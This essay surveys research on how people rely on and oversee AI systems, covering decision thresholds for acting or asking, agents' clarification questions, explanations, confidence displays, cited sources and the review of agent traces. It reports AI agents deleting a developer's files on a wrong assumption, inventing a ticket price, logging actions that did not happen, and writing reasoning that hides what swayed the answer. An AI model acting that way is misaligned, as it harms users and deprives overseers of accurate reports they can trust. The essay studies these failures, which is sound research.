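Jones and colleagues repeated their first experiment without telling students the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 90% of students if it had been right in the previous four, and 89% if it had been wrong in all four. In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, and asked about answers the students had been confident in. The table shows how many students gave up a correct answer after talking to the model.

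| Model's previous four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

People who received feedback learned to resist a model that had always been wrong, but without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference to whether people followed it. Students in the second experiment still followed the model that was always wrong, although they had some doubts and afterwards rated it as mistaken more often than the one that was always right.

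Experience reduced participants' trust more readily than it increased it. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. After four correct answers, GPT-5 persuaded 90%. This rise was not significant, although a further comparison that accounted for how often the model was right found a significant rise. Five short conversations are also much less experience than people get with an assistant they use every day.

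The feedback in these experiments was immediate and unambiguous, which is rare outside a laboratory. Dictation software provides feedback that is nearly as clear, because users can see the wrong word on the screen. Someone who asks a chatbot for career advice may wait years for the result, and even then cannot tell how much the advice contributed to it. Experience can therefore correct overreliance where errors are visible, but visible errors can also lead people to underuse the system.

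General warnings that a system sometimes fails are a weak substitute for feedback, because they don't identify which answers to check. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who read about the risks of using language models for health information trusted the models less on every measured aspect of trust. But they were just as confident as the other participants that they could decide when to use one.

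Pilots have an advantage here, because training can show them failures they may never meet in ordinary flying. Even so, training managers told Woods and Sarter that new cockpit systems took more time to learn than the training allowed. One said the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off.

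## When should the system act, ask or do nothing?

A pilot who switches off the automation has judged that its help isn't worth having at that moment. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that software could make a similar judgement about its own help. The paper describes mixed-initiative interfaces, which combine direct manipulation with agents. The user and the system both work on a task, and either can take the next step.

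Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on to the email program Outlook that helped people schedule meetings. Whenever the user opened a message, a classifier estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If the probability was high, LookOut worked out the date and time from the text and filled in an appointment, which she could edit before saving. If it was moderate, LookOut asked whether she wanted this help. If it was low, LookOut did nothing, and she could start it herself by clicking an icon.

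### The threshold for acting

The required probability depends on what the user gains if LookOut is right and what she loses if it is wrong. Horvitz gives each of the four possible outcomes a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the outcome is for her. The utilities in this table are illustrative.

| | She wants to schedule | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1.0 | 0.8 |
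| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

An unwanted calendar window is a small nuisance, so it lowers utility only from 0.9 to 0.8. If LookOut misses a meeting, the user has to find the right day and type in the details.

Let p be the probability that she wants to schedule. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

acting: p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0.8

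doing nothing: p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 0.9

Compared with doing nothing, acting gains her 0.6 if she wants to schedule and loses her 0.1 if she does not. The two choices are equally good when 0.6p = 0.1(1 − p). Solving the same equation for any four utilities gives the threshold p*, above which the system should act:

p* = loss ÷ (loss + gain)

loss = u(no action, not wanted) − u(action, not wanted)

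gain = u(action, wanted) − u(no action, wanted)

In the example, p* is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, so LookOut should open the calendar even when the chance that the user needs it is only one in five.

Now suppose the action is to send a client an invitation that the user cannot take back, and that an unwanted invitation has a utility of 0. The loss rises to 0.9 and p* to 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If an unwanted action loses her 99 times what a wanted one gains her, the system should act only when the probability that she wants the action is at least 99%. The designers of RADAR weighed loss against gain by judgement when they set a high threshold for users who might not recognise a wrong label.

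### Asking as a third choice

Asking also has two utilities, depending on whether the user wants to schedule. If she does, being asked is slightly worse than getting help at once, so its utility might be 0.9. If she doesn't, the question is a minor nuisance, with a utility of perhaps 0.85. Comparing asking with doing nothing gives one threshold, and comparing it with acting gives another.

| If the action is unwanted | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
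|---|---|---|---|
| She can easily close it (utility 0.8) | below 9% | 9% to 33% | above 33% |
| She cannot undo it (utility 0) | below 9% | 9% to 89% | above 89% |

When the system cannot undo its mistakes, it should ask in many cases where it would otherwise have acted.

But asking is not always a safe compromise. If the user is concentrating hard, a question might have a utility of only 0.8 when she wants help and 0.7 when she does not. Opening a calendar that she can easily close would then be better in both cases, so LookOut should never ask.

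The utilities also determine what should happen if she doesn't answer. LookOut withdrew its question and did nothing, but the Apple Watch acts. When it detects a fall, it asks whether the wearer is all right and calls the emergency services if there is no answer within 60 seconds, as Mutlu describes in the lecture *AI as Design Material*. An unnecessary call is embarrassing, but a wearer who doesn't answer may be unconscious and need help.

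### Making wrong guesses cheap

Horvitz set out twelve principles, several of which reduce the harm from a wrong guess. One is to do less but do it correctly. If a message suggested meeting "next week" and LookOut could not work out which day was meant, it showed the user that week in the calendar instead of guessing a day for the appointment. Another is to make unwanted help easy to dismiss. The user could tell LookOut to go away, or ignore its question until it disappeared.

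Such features lower the threshold for acting. If they raise the utility of an unwanted calendar from 0.8 to 0.87, p* falls from 14% to 5%, so LookOut can help with more messages even though its classifier has not improved. Making the help easy to start by hand raises the threshold. If one click on the icon raises the utility of a missed meeting from 0.4 to 0.8, p* rises to 33%, so LookOut can act on fewer messages.

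Timing matters too. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before opening the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a certain length. LookOut therefore delayed its offer according to the length of the message. Users could also set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves.

Horvitz reports no comparison of people working with and without LookOut, so the early case for the method was mainly mathematical. Microsoft showed LookOut in a 1998 television commercial, but according to Mutlu it never became a product.

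### What the Office Assistant left out

In January 1997 Microsoft released a different design to the public, the Office Assistant, an animated character best known in its paper clip form, Clippy. It grew out of Lumiere, a research project that Horvitz and his colleagues had begun in 1993.

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for the spreadsheet program Excel that used a person's recent actions to estimate what she was trying to do and whether she would welcome help. For example, the estimated probability that she wanted help rose if she searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and then paused. When this probability passed a threshold that she controlled, a small window offered advice. According to Horvitz's *Lumiere Project*, a slider in the window let her choose between "bother me less" and "bother me more". The window did not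 interrupt her typing, and it vanished with a short apology if she ignored it.

The Office Assistant kept the probabilistic models of users' goals and extended them to thousands of goals in each program. It also kept the analysis of typed questions and used information about the current document. But it dropped the lasting profile of the user's skills and most of the reasoning about sequences of actions, and it no longer combined the user's typed words with their recent actions. Most importantly, it did not use the probability that the user wanted help to decide when to offer it. The probabilistic models worked only when the user asked for help, while a separate set of simple rules made the character appear with tips. Horvitz writes that the researchers had worried these tips would distract people.

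Microsoft had not used Horvitz's method to time the Assistant's tips, so the unwanted tips are poor evidence against the method. Horvitz has an interest in saying this, but the 1998 paper already listed what had been left out.

It is less clear that users would have welcomed the full version. Early in the project, the researchers had experts watch users' screens from another room and send them advice, which the users thought came from an experimental help system. Even the experts were often unsure what a user was trying to do. Users took bad advice seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts then thought they had guessed correctly and gave more advice of the same kind. A wrong offer can therefore waste much more of a user's time than a glance takes. A program that learns from users' behaviour could also draw the same false conclusion as the experts.

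### Calibrated probabilities and known costs

Horvitz's method works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.7 to a group of messages, but the user wants an invitation sent for only half of them. The system sends the invitations because 0.7 is above its threshold of 0.6. Sending them has an expected utility of 0.5, compared with 0.65 for doing nothing, so the user would be better off without the system. Overconfidence, which is common in language models, makes a system act when it should ask.

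The method also requires an estimate of how bad each outcome is for the user. LookOut's user saw the unwanted windows and could say how much they bothered her. But if an assistant skips messages and the user never sees them, she can't judge how much those errors matter, so she has no such basis for setting a threshold.

Agents can also misjudge how much harm an action would do. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions appeared irreversible. An agent that asked before each of these would rarely interrupt anyone, but it would have to recognise them. The agent that deleted the developer's 48,000 files had assumed they belonged to a disposable copy. On that assumption, even a perfect calculation of expected utility would have favoured deleting them.

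### Which questions are worth asking?

LookOut had one question to ask. An agent that receives the request "book a flight to London" could ask about the date, the budget, the airport or the number of stops. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, extend Horvitz's approach to such choices. For each possible question, the agent estimates how good its best action would be after hearing the answer, averaged over the likely answers. It then subtracts the value of the best action it could take now. The difference is the value of information, and the agent asks only if this exceeds the cost to the user:

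value of best action after the answer − value of best action now > cost of the question

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants a morning flight and a 30% chance that she wants an evening one. If the right flight is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, booking the morning flight now is worth 0.7 on average. Asking first guarantees the right flight, so the question adds 0.3. If the wrong flight is worth 0.9 to her, the question adds only 0.03. The agent is 70% confident in both cases, so a rule to ask whenever confidence is below 80% would make it ask in both.

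Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question.

Whether an agent should ask a question depends partly on whether the user can correct it afterwards. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues had agents answer ambiguous factual questions. In one version the agent's answer was final, and in the other a simulated user could correct it. When corrections were possible, an agent that estimated the value of information asked fewer questions and also needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Agents using the other methods did not adapt this way. A user who gets an answer about the wrong year's election can say so in a few words,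 which may be less trouble than answering a question first.

The method also did well when the agent's choice was final. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as one for non-dairy milk, it satisfied about as many preferences as an agent that always asked, but needed one-eleventh as many questions.

### Do agents ask when a request is ambiguous?

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that language models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely asked for clarification when they had to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents improved their answers but made them even less likely to ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier tests in which agents tended to make up missing details that their tools needed, and ten language models asked for clarification too rarely, especially late in a conversation.

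More computation does not necessarily help a system decide when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. The agents seemed to use the extra effort to compose an answer rather than to check whether they had understood the question.

A wrong assumption can be hard to spot in the result. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search the web and write long reports. They first looked at how three junior researchers reworded their requests after seeing a report. The original requests often lacked the right technical terms, preferences about the answer, or limits such as a time or place. They then removed such details from existing test questions, in one case replacing the names of two drug classes with "pain relievers" and "enzyme inhibitors".

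The reports met the original need less well, but their citations supported the text about as often as before. The agents usually didn't indicate that anything was missing. When they did, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. A reader who checks the sources of such a report may find nothing wrong, even though the report answers a different question from the one she had in mind.

People do not always ask either. In a block-building task described in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), a human builder given the ambiguous instruction to do "the same thing" on the other side started building, and then discovered how much work had to be mirrored. A language model given such instructions asked what they meant. People can often safely start without asking because they notice trouble as it develops and a partner can stop them.

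Some agents seem to ask more when the work is harder. Anthropic analysed 500,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped on its own, the most common reason (35% of stops) was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. These records cannot show whether it asked at the right moments, or how often it should have asked but did not.

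### When should an agent ask?

A question that would help at the start of a task can be useless halfway through. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed part of a task's instructions and supplied it after the agent had done a set share of the work. The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts at tasks that relied on various software tools.

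| When the agent got the missing information | Goal was unclear | Source of data was missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An unclear goal affects almost everything an agent does, so the agent needs to clarify it early. It can sometimes find the right data by exploring, which may be why information about data loses its value more slowly than information about the goal. Very late information can even do harm if the agent tries to fit it into nearly finished work. However, the numbers of tasks were small, and the pattern did not hold everywhere. In code-repair tasks with a missing rule, agents told the rule after 90% of the work still succeeded more often than those never told (68% compared with 56%).

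Gulati and colleagues also observed each model in 100 sessions on incomplete office tasks, where it was free to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the goal was unclear, even the models that asked did so too late for the answer to help much.

### How many questions are enough?

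An agent can also ask too many questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models customer-service and shopping tasks, with language models playing the customers. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. The researchers then capped the number of questions, not counting compulsory steps such as identity checks. They scored the burden on the user as one point per question, plus up to two more points if the question was hard to read or not worth asking.

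| Maximum questions | Reduction in cost to the user | Share of task score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The task scores understate what is lost by capping questions, because agents could do much of the work without asking anything. A cap of one question removed about half of the improvement that came from asking. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how much the user values her attention, as in Horvitz's calculation. Simply telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden on the user by only 16%.

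The models differed widely in how much they gained from each question. In telephone and internet support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A model that asks well should therefore be allowed to ask more questions. In a test on software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that a model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Extra questions often brought no improvement, partly because the answers added irrelevant information.

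Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule adapted from Dong and colleagues. Under the same cap, it did worse than letting the agent choose its own questions. But the adapted rule estimated how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs, not how much it would improve the result. An agent can learn a lot about a user's taste in colours, for example, without getting better at finding her a shirt that fits.

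In the shopping tasks, each customer had about seven requirements that she would state only if asked, and even agents with no cap obtained only 31% of them. Some of these agents were thus asking needless questions while failing to ask necessary ones.

### What an interruption costs

How tiring a question is depends more on whether it was worth asking than on its length. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations from Zhang and colleagues' tests that contained equal numbers of questions. When they judged one conversation more tiring, it was the one with less worthwhile questions about 74% of the time. The number of words in the questions predicted their choice only 57% of the time, close to chance. A system wastes a customer's attention if it asks her to confirm her only order, but not if it asks her to approve a replacement. The annotators read the conversations rather than taking part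 in them, so their judgements are only a rough guide to how customers would feel.

Studies of programmers provide more direct evidence about timing. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) notes that how much an interruption disrupts people depends on their mental load and what they are doing. According to *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), 90% of participants in a 65-person study preferred an assistant that took account of what they were doing, compared with 47% for one that was always present. In another study it cites, delaying code suggestions until a better moment raised the share programmers accepted from 4.9% to 18.6%.

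*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a tool that holds back suggestions while a programmer is typing fast or making many corrections. But a programmer who makes many corrections may be busy, or she may be stuck and would welcome help. Acceptance rates cannot show which is true, because they exclude the suggestions the tool held back.

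## Do explanations help people notice errors?

When a system acts without asking, its user has to judge the result herself, and designers often try to help her with an explanation. Suppose an email filer puts her dentist's bill in the House folder. The interface could show her any of these things:

| What the interface shows | Example |
|---|---|
| Why | Your House folder has many messages with the words "invoice" and "drilling". |
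| Why not | Health came second because you have filed only four messages there. |
| What if | She crosses out "drilling", and the first choice changes to Health. |
| How the system works in general | The filer compares the words in each new message with those in every folder. |
| Sources | Links to the three earlier messages most like this one. |
| Confidence | House has a probability of 55%. |
| Trace | A list of steps: opened the message, compared the folders, moved the message. |

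Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, reviewed 222 papers and found that most could be sorted by the questions researchers expected users to ask, such as "Why did the system do X?" Researchers had not always got these questions from actual users, who may be less curious. *Are Explanations Always Important?* found, in interviews with 21 people about intelligent systems already in use, that viewing an explanation tended to take more effort than people expected it to be worth. In app reviews, Eiband found that people mostly wanted to know more about the film Netflix had suggested, and cared less about how Netflix chose it.

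Explanations can make users feel informed, help them understand the system, or help them catch its errors. A questionnaire measures only whether users feel informed, and a knowledge test measures only whether they understand the system. To find out whether users catch errors, researchers have to give them some wrong results and count how many they reject.

An explanation can make people feel informed, help them understand the system, or help them notice its errors, and it can do one of these without the others. Someone who reads that the filer "considers many factors" may feel informed but has learned nothing. A person who understands how the filer weighs words may still not look at the misfiled dentist's bill. If the interface shows the phrase "drilling, upper left molar" next to the folder's name, even someone who knows nothing about classifiers can catch the mistake at once.

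### Teaching people how the system works

Early experiments mostly measured understanding, with encouraging results. In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with various kinds of explanation, then tested them on how it worked. People who read why the system had behaved as it did understood it better and trusted it more. Those who read why it had not done something else understood it less well but still performed adequately.

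Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested how detailed an explanation should be. They built a music recommender, played up to eight recommended songs to each of 17 people, and gave them printed explanations of the choices. The explanations varied in soundness (how truthfully each part describes the system) and completeness (how much of the system they cover). The recommender chose songs by combining 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo and energy. The soundest explanations described these trees, while the least sound ones presented each choice as if a single feature had decided it. The most complete ones also covered how certain the recommender was and how its overall process worked.

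Kulesza and colleagues measured how well listeners understood a system that picked songs for them. After each song, a researcher asked the listener why she thought the system had picked it, and her score was the number of right statements she made minus the number of wrong ones. People given the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the top four scores, while most of those given a moderate version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the moderate version to work best. Very simplified explanations took more mental effort, and people stopped trusting them.

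About four people saw each version, so these rankings are only a hint. The listeners also had a researcher beside them asking questions, so they had more reason to study the sheets than an ordinary user would.

One way to give users a reason is to let them act on the explanation. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built a prototype that looked like an email program and sorted messages into folders such as Hockey and Baseball. Its classifier scored each folder by multiplying two things:

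score = share of all messages already in the folder × probability of the message's words in that folder

Suppose the Hockey folder holds 80 messages and the Baseball folder 20. A new message contains the word "tiger", which is three times as likely in a baseball message. Folder size favours Hockey by four to one and the word favours Baseball by three to one, so the combined odds are four to three for Hockey, a probability of about 57%. The prototype showed the words in a cloud, sized by their influence, and the folder sizes in a bar chart. The user could see that Hockey was favoured only because its folder held more messages, and could correct this by giving "tiger" more weight.

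This approach improved people's understanding of the system by 52% compared with a conventional learning system, and let them correct mistakes up to twice as efficiently. But people who set out to improve an email classifier are already looking for its mistakes. The classifier was also unusually easy to explain, because each word contributes separately to the score. Designers cannot explain a large language model accurately and completely in a picture small enough to fit beside an email.

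### Explanations with nothing in them

In a social psychology experiment, a researcher asked people at a library's photocopier to let her copy five pages before them. When she gave no reason, 60% agreed. When she said she was in a rush, 94% did. But 93% also agreed when she said it was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no information.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with an app that recommended meals. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. One group of ten got no explanations. Another got real ones, which described the calculation and how certain the system was. The third got "placebic" explanations, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

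| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Empty explanations made people feel about as informed as real ones did. If a company evaluates its explanations by asking customers whether they feel they understand the product, empty explanations could therefore score about as well as real ones.

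The results for the salads are harder to interpret because the empty explanation also included a claim that the recommended meal would give the best result. Several people mentioned this claim when they gave their reasons, and it may have persuaded them regardless of the rest of the wording. Choosing the salad was also not a mistake, since the mother would have eaten it if it helped her lose weight. The experiment measured trust and compliance, but it contained no errors for people to notice.

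Empty or misleading explanations do not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible explanations that did not reflect how it worked, and most relied on their own intuition. This may be because more people have opinions about Eurovision songs than about how many calories an algorithm should subtract.

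An explanation can also make a system seem less accurate than it is. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, even though they had seen how often it was right. For example, a user may doubt a correct "dog" label if the explanation highlights a patch of fur that means nothing to her.

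### Better explained, more often believed

By the early 2020s, researchers were testing whether explanations improved people's decisions, with much less encouraging results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

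Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues found something similar with job applications in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*. Their 218 participants read six CVs, each with an algorithm's score for the applicant's suitability, and gave their own scores. Three of the algorithm's scores were accurate, and the other three were 40% too low. Half the participants also got an explanation of each score. The researchers expected the explanations to help, because participants could compare the stated reasons with the CV and notice when they did not match.

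People moved away from the incorrect scores, so they noticed something was wrong, but those with explanations moved away less. When the scores were accurate, the explanations made little difference.

This is probably because an explanation presents the evidence for an answer, and most wrong answers have some evidence in their favour. If an algorithm gives an applicant a low score because of a two-year gap in her employment, a reader can confirm that explanation by finding the gap in her CV. But the score may still be far too low because the algorithm ignored everything she did before the gap. To notice this error, the reader has to think about what the explanation leaves out, which is harder than confirming what it includes.

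*To Trust or to Think?* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think about an AI's suggestions. In an experiment, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals, and the study compared ordinary explanations with three other designs. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. These designs reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction would therefore probably reject the most effective ones. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

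Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. They expressed the difference as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the individual results:

g ≈ (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

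By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the g of −0.23 here is a small loss. The loss is relative to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, so people may still have done better with AI than without it. For example, if a doctor is right in 80% of cases, an AI system in 90%, and the two together in 86%, the doctor has improved, but her patients would have done better with the AI system alone. In general, the combination did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse on tasks that involved making a decision than on those that involved creating something.

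Explanations and displays of the system's confidence made no significant difference on average. The experiments came out between 2020 and 2023, so they mostly concern advice on single decisions. They provide little evidence about agents, which can do far more work than a person has time to repeat.

### Showing confidence

A confidence display has a narrower purpose than an explanation. It is meant only to direct the user's attention to the results most worth checking. If an assistant gets 20 results in 100 wrong and a user has time to check 25, she will find about five errors by picking at random. If she checks the 25 with the lowest confidence ratings and all the errors are among them, she will find all 20. But if the ratings are no better than chance, as Rabanser and colleagues found for most models on airline tasks, she will still find only about five, and the ratings will have given her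 a false reason to trust the rest.

Even an informative certainty rating can have the wrong effect. In Eiband and colleagues' meal experiment, the four people who chose the salad after real explanations said they did so because the system was so certain. Five others also saw the high certainty but kept to the mother's preference because the alternatives were nearly as good. They treated the rating as a fact about the meal plan and weighed it against her preference, which the app had no information about.

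Expressing uncertainty in words can help when numbers are unavailable. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged a model's answers more accurately when its wording matched its internal confidence, though they did not get more questions right. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong ones. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

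Whether highlighting uncertainty helps also depends on how the uncertainty is measured. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2025) gave 30 programmers code written by a model, with some parts highlighted as uncertain. Highlighting the words to which the model had given the lowest probability was no better than highlighting nothing. A low probability need not indicate an error, since a model may give similar probabilities to "total" and "sum" as names for a variable when either would work. Programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights marked the parts that a separate model predicted they were most likely to change.

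### Showing sources

Many chatbots now link their statements to web pages. In principle, a source is the best kind of explanation for catching errors, because readers can compare the chatbot's claim with something the chatbot did not write, but they have to open the source to do this.

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, studied how 372 people used sources while writing short essays on questions such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. Each person had to have at least four rounds of conversation with a chatbot and cite at least four sources. The researchers compared four layouts for the chatbot's sources: a list that people had to unfold, cards that appeared when they pointed at a citation, a list at the foot of each answer, and a sidebar with each source next to the sentence it supported.

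| Layout | Sources cited in the essay | Times a source was opened | Total time spent reading sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfolding list | 5.4 | 4.5 | 69 s |
| Cards on pointing | 5.4 | 1.2 | 23 s |
| List at the foot | 5.5 | 2.2 | 41 s |
| Sidebar | 5.5 | 2.6 | 52 s |

The chatbot showed people about 26 citations over the session. They often pointed at citations but opened less than one source per round. With the pop-up cards, they cited more than four times as many sources as they opened, so they knew most of the evidence in those essays only from a title and a snippet. They seem to have used the previews as a substitute for reading the sources.

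The layouts made no significant difference to how much people trusted the chatbot or how transparent they found it. But they did affect how a language model scored people's essays for critical thinking. When the chatbot gave few citations, people with the sidebar scored lower than those with the unfolding list, perhaps because the extra column divided their attention. By He and Liu's estimates, the sidebar began to help at very roughly 20 citations, slightly fewer than the average session had.

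None of this shows whether people catch more errors, because the researchers did not plant any. A well-argued essay can still repeat a false claim. A source can only expose an error in the statement it is attached to, so checking sources won't reveal that a whole report answers the wrong question, a problem Wen and colleagues found in research agents.

### Does a model's stated reasoning reflect how it reached its answer?

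Kulesza and colleagues' email prototype computed its word cloud from the same numbers it used to decide where a message went. A chatbot explains its answer by generating more text, which isn't guaranteed to describe what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the answer.

Researchers cannot directly read a language model's real reasons for an answer, but they can introduce a reason and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models a set of example questions in which the correct option was always (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on the next question, even when it was wrong. The reasoning they wrote before answering regularly supported the wrong option without mentioning the pattern. Across 13 kinds of task, such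 biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

Those models came out before companies began training models to reason at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on two models that had this training. They added hints about the answer to the questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Later models may acknowledge such influences more often, but a reader still cannot tell from the text alone whether an explanation has left one out.

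How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on what the reader wants from it. If she wants to predict what the system will do next time, it will mislead her. For example, an agent might say it chose a hotel for its good reviews when it had picked the first one on the page. She would then expect it to read reviews for her next trip.

To catch an error from an explanation, a user needs an argument she can check, but it does not have to be faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer. Whether a proof is correct does not depend on how the model came up with it. Likewise, if an agent recommends a hotel and cites a rating of 4.7, but the hotel's page shows 3.2, she has found a mistake without learning how the agent chose the hotel. Unfaithful reasoning is most harmful when she cannot check it independently and has to judge it by how sensible it sounds.

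Written reasoning is probably more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model adding up fifty numbers may need its intermediate totals to get the sum right, so a reader can learn something from them about how it got there. A model can pick option (A) in a multiple-choice question without writing an argument, so any argument it gives is probably a less reliable guide to how it chose.

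### Reviewing an agent's trace

An agent's trace includes screenshots and command logs, which record what happened, and descriptions, which are more text from the model. Both can be very long. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) argue that ChatGPT's agent mode displays too many steps for users to review, which may discourage them from trying. They also warn that when several agents work on a task, users may take agreement between them as confirmation, though the agents may share a wrong assumption.

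*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find errors in such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its trace contains a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

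In the first study, people used an agent to run three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked. The tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that hit technical faults or ran out of time, the person and agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

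People often had little chance of spotting the mistake from the trace. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added, but the basket held only two. The participant read the log and believed it. With the recipes, the agent usually failed because it did not scroll down to the appetiser section, and a list of actions does not show what the agent never read.

In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was making up a child's ticket price after failing to find the real one, which happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

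For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of shorter summary of finished tasks by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" summary described the answer and process in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer, with ticks beside those the agent had met, and then the assumptions it had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They could always see the full trace.

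| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

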